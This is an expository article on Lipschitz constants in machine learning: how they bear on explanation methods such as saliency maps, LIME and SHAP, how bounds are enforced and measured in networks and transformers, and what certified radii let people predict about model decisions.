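# Lipschitz continuity as a route to interpretable machine learning models

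## What a Lipschitz constant is and what it might explain

A Lipschitz constant, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is a number that limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. A machine learning model is also a function. A credit model takes a list of numbers about an applicant and returns a score, and an image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each class. Neural networks can contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a particular applicant scored badly. Interpretable machine learning tries to make such results understandable, either with models simple enough to read or with methods that explain the outputs of complicated ones.

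Some researchers have proposed using the Lipschitz constant to help interpret models. They reason that if a model's output can change only slowly as its input changes, then what a person learns about one case should carry over to similar cases, and explanations of single outputs should be less erratic. How much of this holds depends on which quantity the bound applies to, and researchers have applied it to at least three.

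### The constant and its variants

Take a function f that turns an input x into a single number. It is Lipschitz continuous if some finite number L satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is a good one-variable example. It maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and is often the last step of a classifier. Its graph is steepest at x = 0, where the slope is 1/4, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/4. This means that two inputs 0.4 apart produce outputs at most 0.1 apart. For inputs of −0.2 and 0.2, the outputs differ by 0.0997, just under that limit.

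Any number above 1/4 also satisfies the inequality. Such a number is a Lipschitz bound, a proven upper limit that may be far above the constant itself. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out that earlier literature gave the sigmoid's constant as 1, which is a valid bound but four times the actual constant. For deep networks, researchers can usually compute only a bound.

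Even the exact constant can allow far more change than occurs between two particular inputs. Between x = 5 and x = 5.4, the sigmoid's output changes by about 0.002, while the constant allows a change of up to 0.1. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input distance within a chosen region, and for inputs above 5 it is about 0.007. Some functions have only local constants. The slope of x² grows without limit, so no single L works everywhere, though on the interval from −1 to 1 the constant is 2. Luo and colleagues explain that the standard form of self-attention, which large language models use to relate the words of a text to one another, also has no global constant. It is Lipschitz on any bounded region, but the bound grows with the size of the input and the length of the text.

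The Lipschitz constant also depends on how distance is measured. Three measures are common when there are several input features. The 1-norm adds up the sizes of the changes in all features, the 2-norm is straight-line distance, and the maximum norm counts only the largest single change. For the function 3x₁ + 4x₂, the Lipschitz constant is 4 under the 1-norm, 5 under the 2-norm and 7 under the maximum norm. The differences can be much larger with many features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and a shift of 0.01 in every one of them is a distance of 0.01 in the maximum norm, about 3.9 in the 2-norm and about 1,505 in the 1-norm. Units affect the constant too, so switching an income feature from dollars to thousands of dollars changes it without changing the model's behaviour. A claim that a network "has Lipschitz constant 1" therefore means little unless the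 distance and scaling are specified.

For differentiable functions, the Lipschitz constant can also be described using the Jacobian, which connects it to explanations. The Jacobian at a point is the table of all the function's slopes there, with one row for each output and one column for each input feature. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small step. If the domain contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the domain. Along the line from x to y, each small segment changes the output by at most the Jacobian norm there times the segment's length, so the total change is at most the largest norm times the distance from x to y. The constant can't be smaller than the largest norm, because near the point where the norm peaks, a tiny step in the most sensitive direction changes the output by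 almost that norm times the step's length.

Many networks are not differentiable everywhere because they contain ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, which creates a kink at zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that the equality still holds if we replace the missing Jacobian with the slopes right beside the kink and every weighted average of them. They also show that software can compute the wrong slope. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the programming library PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero. They proved that networks prone to this error make up a vanishingly small share of all ReLU networks.

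### Gradients and other attributions

When a model has one output, its Jacobian is a single row called the input gradient, which contains the slope of the output with respect to each feature at one point. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to explain image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that, close to a given image, the class score is roughly a linear function whose weights are the gradient, so the features with large weights are the important ones. To make a saliency map, they took the size of the slope at each pixel, or the largest size among the channels for colour images. A small change to a pixel that is bright in the map would change the score a lot.

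A saliency map is one kind of attribution, an explanation that scores each input feature for its part in a prediction. The Lipschitz constant L limits a saliency map made from input gradients because, in the 2-norm, no input gradient can be longer than L. This caps the map's overall brightness but does not determine which pixels are bright.

Raw saliency maps often contain scattered pixels that look random. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They followed a path between two images that humans can't tell apart, and the slopes at a single pixel varied widely along it, although the classifier got every image right. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the resulting maps, with little further gain beyond about 50 copies. The averaged maps look cleaner, but they judged this by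 eye because no correct map is known. They also suggest training networks with a penalty on the size of the slopes, which is close to penalizing a large Lipschitz constant.

Two other widely used methods need no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of them, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of an input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The simple model's weights are the explanation. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on unseen examples relied on words unrelated to either topic, such as "Posting" and "Host".

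*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. If the features of the case are revealed one at a time, each new feature shifts the expected output. A feature's SHAP value is its average shift over all possible orders. In a linear model with independent features, this equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

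### What makes an explanation good

Three standards recur in arguments about these methods, and a Lipschitz bound relates to each of them differently.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

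Stability is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs. It is far easier to measure than faithfulness, but using it as a substitute requires an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that changes a lot between similar inputs while the decision stays the same must be unfaithful. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, since a method that returned the same attribution for every input would be perfectly stable and worthless. The assumption is also open to doubt, because a model may really rely on different background pixels in two nearly identical photographs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) raise this case in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, and answer that someone debugging the model would want to see the background pixels,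 while someone trying to learn about the thing in the photograph would want the explanation to leave them out.

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested it with 32 trained undergraduates and more than 2,100 responses. In forward tests, the students predicted outputs for new inputs; in counterfactual tests, they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an edited version. Of five explanation methods, LIME improved accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points, and a method based on similar known cases improved it by about 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so a smoother saliency map may look better without making the model easier to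 predict.

In an older, stricter sense of the word, defined in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a model is simulatable if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still follows that usage, for instance by limiting the depth of decision trees. A Lipschitz bound doesn't help here, because a network with ten million parameters has too many calculations to step through even if its constant is 1. The bound could plausibly improve prediction in Hase and Bansal's sense, especially in counterfactual tests, where the person already knows the output for a neighbouring input.

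### Three constants that are easy to confuse

Papers on interpretability use each of the following Lipschitz constants. Here ∇f is the input gradient and φ maps an input to its explanation.

| Constant of | Inequality | What a small value guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| the model | ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ | similar inputs get similar outputs |
| its gradient (curvature) | ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ H · ‖x − y‖ | similar inputs have similar slopes |
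| the explanation map | ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − y‖ | similar inputs get similar explanations |

H can be large even when L is small. For example, the function f(x) = 0.01 · sin(100x) has slope cos(100x), which never exceeds 1 in size, so L = 1, but H = 100. The output is 0 at both x = 0 and x ≈ 0.031, but the slope is +1 at the first point and −1 at the second. Someone explaining the model by its gradient would therefore say that raising x raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. Conversely, the function 1000x has L = 1,000 and H = 0, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

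Real networks show the same split. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter its saliency map. The altered picture looked almost identical, and the network still recognised the breed, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the two maps were strikingly different. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) attributes this kind of failure to large curvature. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, by Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), makes the connection exact using the Hessian. This is the table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. If the Hessian's norm never exceeds some value, the gradient can change by at most that value times the length of the path between two inputs.

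When the explanation is the gradient itself, λ and H are equal. For other methods, λ depends on how the method builds its scores. SHAP uses differences between outputs, and *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on its λ from the model's L. So "smoother models have more stable explanations" can be true of one method and false of another for the same network.

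### How the idea reached explanations

Lipschitz bounds came into deep learning for two reasons that had little to do with understanding models. The first was the discovery of adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. These are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier choose the wrong class. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can resist such changes if its scores are far enough from the point where the decision flips. The second reason was the Wasserstein GAN of 2017, which learns to generate images by training one network against another that compares real images with generated ones. Jordan and Dimakis note that the method requires the comparing network to have a bounded Lipschitz constant. This requirement gave engineers a reason to develop ways of imposing a bound.

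In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied Lipschitz continuity to the map from inputs to explanations. They applied it only locally, because very different inputs shouldn't be expected to have similar explanations. Later work also considered the smoothness of the model itself. Khan and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which Fel and colleagues found that networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 were better suited to explanation, and offer their own theorems as a further reason to train smooth models.

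By now the bound has attracted five separate claims:

- A person who knows the model's output for one case can put limits on its output for any nearby case.
- If a model adds a network to a simple readable formula, and the network's Lipschitz constant is smaller than the formula's slope for some feature, the network cannot reverse the direction of that feature's effect.
- Smoother models have more stable attributions.
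- In certain image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the input gradient shows how the picture would have to change for the class to change.
- The bound can itself explain a decision, because together with the model's score it gives a distance within which no change to the input would have altered the outcome.

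## How the constant is enforced and measured, and at what cost

Each of these claims depends on the model having a small Lipschitz constant, and most also require a proven bound on it. Ordinary training provides neither, so researchers either compute a bound for a trained network or restrict the network during training so that a bound holds whatever its final weights are.

### The layer-by-layer bound

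A typical network alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function, such as ReLU, to each result. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its stretch factors are called singular values. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the Lipschitz constant of the multiplication in the 2-norm. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

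If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can at most multiply it by six. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the weight matrices therefore gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The calculation takes little compute, but the bound is often far too high.

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first weight matrix, W₁ = diag(2, 0.1), doubles the first input and shrinks the second to a tenth. The second matrix, W₂ = (0.1, 2), adds 0.1 times the first hidden value to 2 times the second. The spectral norms are 2 and about 2.0025, so the product is about 4.0. But the network as a whole computes

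0.1 · 2x₁ + 2 · 0.1x₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂

and the slope vector (0.2, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.28. The bound is 14 times too large. ReLUs between the layers would not change this, because the network is steepest where both hidden values are positive, and there the formula is the same.

The product bound is calculated as if the direction the first layer stretches most were also the direction the second layer is most sensitive to. Here the first layer doubles x₁, but the second gives it almost no weight. Suppose the output is a credit score between 0 and 1, and two applicants' inputs are 0.5 apart. The true constant limits the difference between their scores to 0.14, while the product bound limits it to 2, which is uninformative because the scores can't differ by more than 1.

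Depth makes this worse because the excess multiplies too. An excess factor of 2 at each of 50 layers comes to about 10^15. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, also raise the bound. If the block has constant C, the sum can have a constant as high as 1 + C, so even a block with a constant of 1 doubles the bound.

### Enforcing a bound during training

The loosest approach is a gradient penalty. Each training step computes input gradients at some data points and penalizes large ones. This flattens the network at those points but guarantees nothing elsewhere. For example, a smooth staircase function has zero slope in the middle of each step, so a penalty measured only there would be zero no matter how steeply the function rose between steps.

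Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, penalized the network's largest slope over the training set. The network did better on test data and may well have become smoother, but its layer-by-layer bound hardly changed, so the penalty did little to lower the guaranteed limit on its slope.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so every layer has a constant of 1 and the product of these constants is also 1. Computing the norm exactly is slow, so programs usually estimate it by power iteration. They repeatedly multiply a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most, then measure how much the matrix stretches it.

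*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, warns that this estimate approaches the norm from below. A program that stops early divides by too small a number, which leaves the layer's constant slightly above 1, so any guarantee that relies on the constant is too generous. The tutorial recommends methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration. It also describes an audit of the code for an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, yet attacks within the certified distance succeeded on more digits than that figure allows.

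Spectral normalisation also lowers the bound without bringing it proportionally closer to the true constant. In the example above, it turns W₁ into diag(1, 0.05) and W₂ into about (0.05, 1). The bound falls to 1 and the true constant to 0.07, so the bound is still 14 times the true constant. Someone who knew only the bound would greatly overestimate how sensitive the model is to its input.

A third approach lets each training step change the weights freely, then projects them back to a nearby matrix that meets the limit. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared several ways of doing this. They note that normalisation shrinks all of a matrix's singular values together, while a cap lowers only those that are too large. A cap of 1 would turn W₁ into diag(1, 0.1), leaving the smaller singular value unchanged. Since computing singular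 values after every step is slow, they approximate the cap with polynomials of the weight matrix.

They also found that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects how small a bound a network can have at a given accuracy. Muon, whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, did better than the widely used AdamW. In one comparison, two small image classifiers both reached about 45% accuracy, but the one trained using Muon with a cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained using AdamW with ordinary weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon-trained network also lost accuracy more slowly under attack, so the difference in bounds reflected at least some difference in the networks' behaviour.

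The strictest approach makes every singular value of a matrix equal to 1. The matrix is then orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects its inputs without changing any distance. Because it stretches no direction more than another, the mismatch in the example can't occur between two orthogonal matrices.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build these matrices out of reflections. They start from a freely trainable matrix V, with independent columns, and compute

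W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. W reverses the part of the input that lies along V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W sends (3, 1) to (−1, −3), and both have length √10. Earlier methods approximated an orthogonal matrix through repeated steps, and the approximation could fail. Lai and colleagues saw one of them lose orthogonality during training even with 64-bit arithmetic.

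A layer can also stay within the limit without being exactly orthogonal. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale each column of the weight matrix according to its size and its overlap with the other columns. This guarantees a constant of at most 1 and needs no matrix inversion. In the running example, it turns W₁ into the identity matrix and W₂ into about (0.22, 0.98), and both the bound and the true constant equal 1. Rescaling changes the function the network computes, so in practice it has to be in place throughout training.

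### Why ReLU loses slope

Even with well-behaved matrices, ReLU causes trouble. The absolute value |x| has a slope of −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a network with a constant of 1 ought to be able to produce it. With ReLUs, the obvious way is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| if the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x) and the last layer adds the two results after ReLU. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant, although the true constant is 1. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 leaves |x|/2, which has half the slope. For any x, ReLU sets one member of the pair to zero, so that unit contributes nothing to the slope. Brau and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Anil and colleagues that no plain stack of ReLU layers with norms limited to 1 can represent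 |x| at full slope.

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group in descending order, so no values are deleted. Given the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), it returns (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) turns that into |x|. The network produces |x| with its full slope, even though both weight layers have a norm of only 1. Anil and colleagues proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, but their proof limits the layers in the maximum norm and does not carry over directly to the 2-norm.

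ReLU becomes usable if the network has residual connections. For example, the block x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x| and has a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with a constant of 1 on a bounded region.

If a norm-limited ReLU network without residual connections barely responds to a feature, the cause may be slope lost in the layers rather than a weak effect in the data. GroupSort removes this ambiguity, but the network still has kinks, where a gradient explanation can reverse.

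### Measuring a network after training

For a network trained without a Lipschitz constraint, the easiest way to estimate the constant is to compute the norm of the Jacobian at many inputs and take the largest. This gives a lower bound, because the sample may miss a steeper point. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound.

The constant can be computed exactly for small ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear wherever the pattern of on and off units stays the same. The constant is the largest slope among the patterns that occur. With ReLUs added, the two-unit example has four patterns, with slope vectors (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2). The last vector is the longest, and its length, 0.28, is the constant. A hundred units allow up to 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30.

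Jordan and Dimakis used integer programming, which represents each unit as a variable that is 0 or 1 and can rule out many activation patterns at once. But the exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects any method to stay fast on every large network. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) covers integer programming alongside methods that need less computation, such as convex relaxations and statistical estimates based on extreme values.

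Khromov and Singh measured how far apart the lower and upper bounds are in practice. They began with a network small enough to check thoroughly. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, and they trained it to sort 45 points into three classes without error.

| Method | Estimate of the constant |
|---|---|
| Largest slope at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Largest slope at 1 million points covering the whole input area | 144.2 |
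| Product of the layers' norms | 389.1 |

Sampling at the training points came within 6% of the thorough search, while the product was 2.7 times too high. The paper explains that the network is steepest near the boundaries between classes, and in this case the training points lay close to them.

The gap is much larger in real networks. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, the lower and upper bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10^27 before training began. Computing the slopes at all 1.2 million training images would take almost as long as training the network, so Khromov and Singh sampled 200,000. On the smaller ResNet18, a sample of that size gave a value about 10% below the maximum for the full training set.

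They argue that the sampled value is much closer to the constant that matters for realistic inputs. To test this, they took the 1,000 images at which ResNet18 was steepest and blended them in pairs. The slopes at the blends were higher overall, but by less than a factor of 2. This is good evidence about inputs resembling the training images, but it can't rule out a steep spot elsewhere, since nobody can cover a space of 150,528 dimensions with a grid as they did for the toy network. For an ordinary deep network, the sampled estimate is therefore believable but not guaranteed, and the guaranteed upper bound is too large to use.

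Sampled values are still useful for comparing models. Khromov and Singh found that slopes grow during training, and in one small network the largest sampled slope rose 63-fold. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the largest sampled slope rose from 148 for a very narrow network to 756 for one twice as wide, then fell to 106 for one eight times as wide. The peak came near the size at which a network can just fit all its training data. A larger model can therefore be smoother than a smaller one even when training doesn't enforce smoothness.

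### Transformers

These methods are hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind large language models, because of self-attention. Self-attention scores pairs of words by multiplying their vectors, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns a weighted average of the vectors. The inputs therefore determine both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

A small example shows why no constant holds for all inputs. Suppose the numbers 0, R and −R represent three words, and every trained weight is 1. The attention output for the first word is 0. If the first word's number rises slightly, attention shifts from −R towards R, and the output rises with a slope of (2R² + 1)/3. The slope is 1 when R = 1, 67 when R = 10 and 6,667 when R = 100.

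Newhouse and colleagues changed the architecture to avoid this. They scaled down the attention scores, which gives attention a constant of 1 if its input vectors have a size of at most 1. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, so that a block with a constant of 1 no longer doubles the bound. They also removed layer normalisation, a common rescaling step, and limited the weight matrices after every training step.

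This worked well on a small model trained on Shakespeare, which reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each correctly predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word).

| Limit on each weight matrix's norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard baseline) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
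| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The model in the last row also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. Its bound is so large because the safeguards work only while internal vectors have a size of at most 1. Once the weight limit rises above 1, the bound again multiplies from layer to layer.

A bound of 10^264 is useless for understanding the model. It guarantees that the output changes by less than 1 only for inputs less than 10^−264 apart, and any two different inputs stored as 32-bit numbers are farther apart than that. The true constant may be far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues take the modest internal values as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, but this is weak evidence because a function can have small values and steep slopes at once.

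The bound of 10 also doesn't rule out a change in the predicted word when one input word is swapped for another. It measures distance by the word whose vector changes the most, and a swap can move that vector by up to 2. The bound therefore allows the output to move by up to 20, which is more than enough to change the prediction.

Smooth transformers seem expressive enough in principle. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) proves that transformers with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output target with the same constant on a bounded set of inputs. But the attention layers need a step size that depends on the range of inputs reaching each layer, and Furuya and colleagues say this range is generally hard to estimate precisely. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those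 of convolutional image models.

### Large image classifiers

Image classifiers have progressed much more. Researchers judge them by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the bound guarantees that no change up to a stated distance would alter the predicted class. The standard large test is ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

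The strongest recent results come from BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from their reflection layers, and from a much larger design, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). LipNeXt has no convolutions, the sliding filters that most image classifiers use. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. So LipNeXt shifts some of its features by one position and mixes the features with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the others unchanged. During training, the optimizer updates each matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices and corrects the accumulated rounding error once per pass through the data.

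| Model | Parameters | Certified distance | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with 2 million generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger distance | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

An ordinary ResNet50 gets about three-quarters of ImageNet images right, so the loss of accuracy is still large, but it is shrinking with scale. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times wider, in tests on 400 of the classes, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at distance 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network deeper stopped helping at around 64 layers. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes and smaller images, a version with 512 million parameters and extra generated data reached 92.7% accuracy, with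 81.7% certified at 36/255.

The two LipNeXt rows in the table suggest that much of the accuracy loss comes from requiring decisions to stay the same over a longer distance. Both models have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the one that had to keep its decisions unchanged over a distance seven times as long is 16 percentage points less accurate. A longer distance requires a bigger lead for the correct class over the runner-up. According to a theoretical argument by Lai and colleagues, a network with a small constant can't produce a large lead on every training image at once. Their training objective therefore puts less emphasis on images that already have a comfortable lead. The bound by itself need not reduce accuracy much, since dividing a classifier's scores by a constant lowers its Lipschitz constant without changing any decision.

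Constraining the Lipschitz constant helps people understand a model because it gives the model's scores a meaningful scale. Brau and colleagues show this on a single CIFAR-10 image. An unconstrained ResNet56 gave the winning class a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. For a network with a constant of at most 1, the predicted class provably stayed the same for any change up to 0.24. A large lead in an unconstrained model is therefore poor evidence that its decision is stable.

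The certified distances are small by human standards. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 36/255 spread evenly over all the values changes each by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255, and a distance of 1 changes each by about two-thirds of a level. Two photographs of the same dog are much further apart than that, so the certified distance for one does not guarantee how the model will classify the other.

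## What the bound lets you predict about outputs

The most direct of the five claims is that one known output limits the outputs near it. If a model returns f(a) for input a, and another input x is at distance d(x, a) from it, the definition of the Lipschitz constant gives

f(a) − L · d(x, a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(a) + L · d(x, a)

If a model with a single input has Lipschitz constant L = 0.5 and returns 1.0 at input 0, its output at input 1 can differ from 1.0 by at most 0.5, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

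### Combining known cases

Each additional known case gives another interval, and the output must lie in all of them. Suppose the same model returns 0.4 at input 3. Input 1 is two units away, so f(1) also lies between −0.6 and 1.4. Together, the two cases place f(1) between 0.5 and 1.4.

With many known cases a₁, a₂ and so on, the ends of the combined interval are

lower(x) = the largest of the values f(aᵢ) − L · d(x, aᵢ)

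upper(x) = the smallest of the values f(aᵢ) + L · d(x, aᵢ)

These two functions are the McShane–Whitney envelopes. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (2004), von Luxburg and Bousquet proved that both envelopes match the model's output in every known case and satisfy the Lipschitz bound. Either envelope could therefore be the model, so narrowing the interval requires more information about the model.

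The width of the interval depends heavily on L. These are the limits on f(1) in the example for different values:

| L | Limits on f(1) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | exactly 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | −4 to 6 |

L can't be below 0.2 here, because the output falls by 0.6 over three units. If L is exactly 0.2, the output must lie on the straight line between the two cases. A loose bound widens the interval just as a large constant does, so the bounds for ordinary deep networks are too large to be useful for predicting outputs.

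The interval helps people who can't run the model, such as a loan applicant who knows only how a few similar applicants scored. Someone who can run the model can compute f(1) directly, but the interval also covers every input in a neighbourhood, which no amount of testing can do.

### Predicting from the nearest case

The envelopes are closely related to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new case the label of the most similar known case. Suppose the known cases are past applicants, and the model's score is +1 for those the bank approved and −1 for those it refused. Let D be the distance between the closest pair of applicants with different outcomes. The score changes by 2 over that distance, so L is at least 2/D.

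For functions with exactly this constant, von Luxburg and Bousquet proved that the midpoint between the two envelopes has the same sign as the nearest known case. Guessing from the most similar past applicant therefore gives the same prediction as taking the middle of the interval.

A trained network's score can lie anywhere between the envelopes, not just at the midpoint. Its decision is certain only where both envelopes have the same sign. This holds within a distance of 1/L from a known case, because the score cannot fall from 1 to 0 over a shorter distance. If L = 2/D, that distance is D/2. So if the closest approved and refused applicants are 2 units apart, the network must give any new applicant within 1 unit of a past case the same decision as that case. For applicants farther from every past case, the network's decision may differ from that of the nearest one.

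### How far one decision extends

The same calculation works around any input whose score is known. When a model decides between two classes by comparing its score with a cutoff, the margin is the distance from the score to the cutoff. The certified radius is

r = margin / L

No change to the input shorter than r can alter the decision, because the score can't reach the cutoff in that distance.

Suppose a lender measures each feature in standard deviations and distance in the 2-norm, and refuses applicants who score below 0.50. One applicant scores 0.38, so the margin is 0.12. If L = 0.3, the radius is 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. If the applicant's recorded income was wrong by less than 0.4 standard deviations, correcting it would not have led to approval. But if income and debt were each wrong by 0.3 standard deviations, the combined error would be about 0.42, which is outside the radius, so correcting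 both might have led to approval.

With more than two classes, the margin is the winning class's lead over the runner-up. L now limits how far the whole list of scores can move, and the quickest way to close a gap between two scores is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount. If the list moves a distance s in the 2-norm, each of the two scores can change by s/√2, so the gap can shrink by √2 · s. The radius is therefore

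r = margin / (√2 · L)

Brau and colleagues give the general formula for other distances. The factor √2 becomes 2 in the maximum norm, where both scores can move by the full amount, and 1 in the 1-norm, where the sizes of the two movements can add up to at most that amount.

This formula treats every gap between classes as if it could close at the fastest possible rate. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) sharpens it by dividing each gap by its own Lipschitz constant and taking the smallest result, which may not belong to the runner-up. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5 and "truck" by 0.8, and the constants of these two gaps are 0.5 and 1.4. No input change smaller than 1.0 can make "dog" overtake "cat", but the guarantee against "truck" ends at about 0.57.

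A user who has the radius r knows that changes smaller than r would not have altered this decision. The radius doesn't identify which features mattered or what change would have been enough to alter it. The nearest input with a different outcome may be much farther away than r, because the model's output may change more slowly between the two inputs than L allows.

A large radius is also not evidence that the decision was right. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate establishes only stability. If the lender's refusal was a mistake, the model makes the same mistake for everyone within the radius.

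People can't estimate the radius by looking at the input, either. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) examined classifiers that take a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, which also gives a Lipschitz bound on a transformed version of the vote shares. The certified radii had very little correlation with the prediction scores, and images with small radii looked much like images with large ones. Part of the mismatch arises because the method caps the radius, and many ImageNet photographs were at the cap.

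### Rescaling the scores

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes its Lipschitz constant L but none of its decisions, so a classifier with L = 1 can make exactly the same decisions as one with L = 100. You therefore can't learn anything about a classifier's decisions from L alone.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) rebutted the belief that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 must be worse classifiers. They showed that if an ordinary network g has constant L, then g/L has constant 1 and the same accuracy and resistance to attack.

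They also proved that if a closed and bounded set of inputs is divided into two classes, each of which is also closed, then some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has the right sign on every input in the set. Because the classes are closed, there is a gap between them. They constructed the function as the distance to the boundary between the classes, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving the input by one unit can't change its distance to the boundary by more than one unit, however jagged the boundary is. For this function, the certified radius is also exact.

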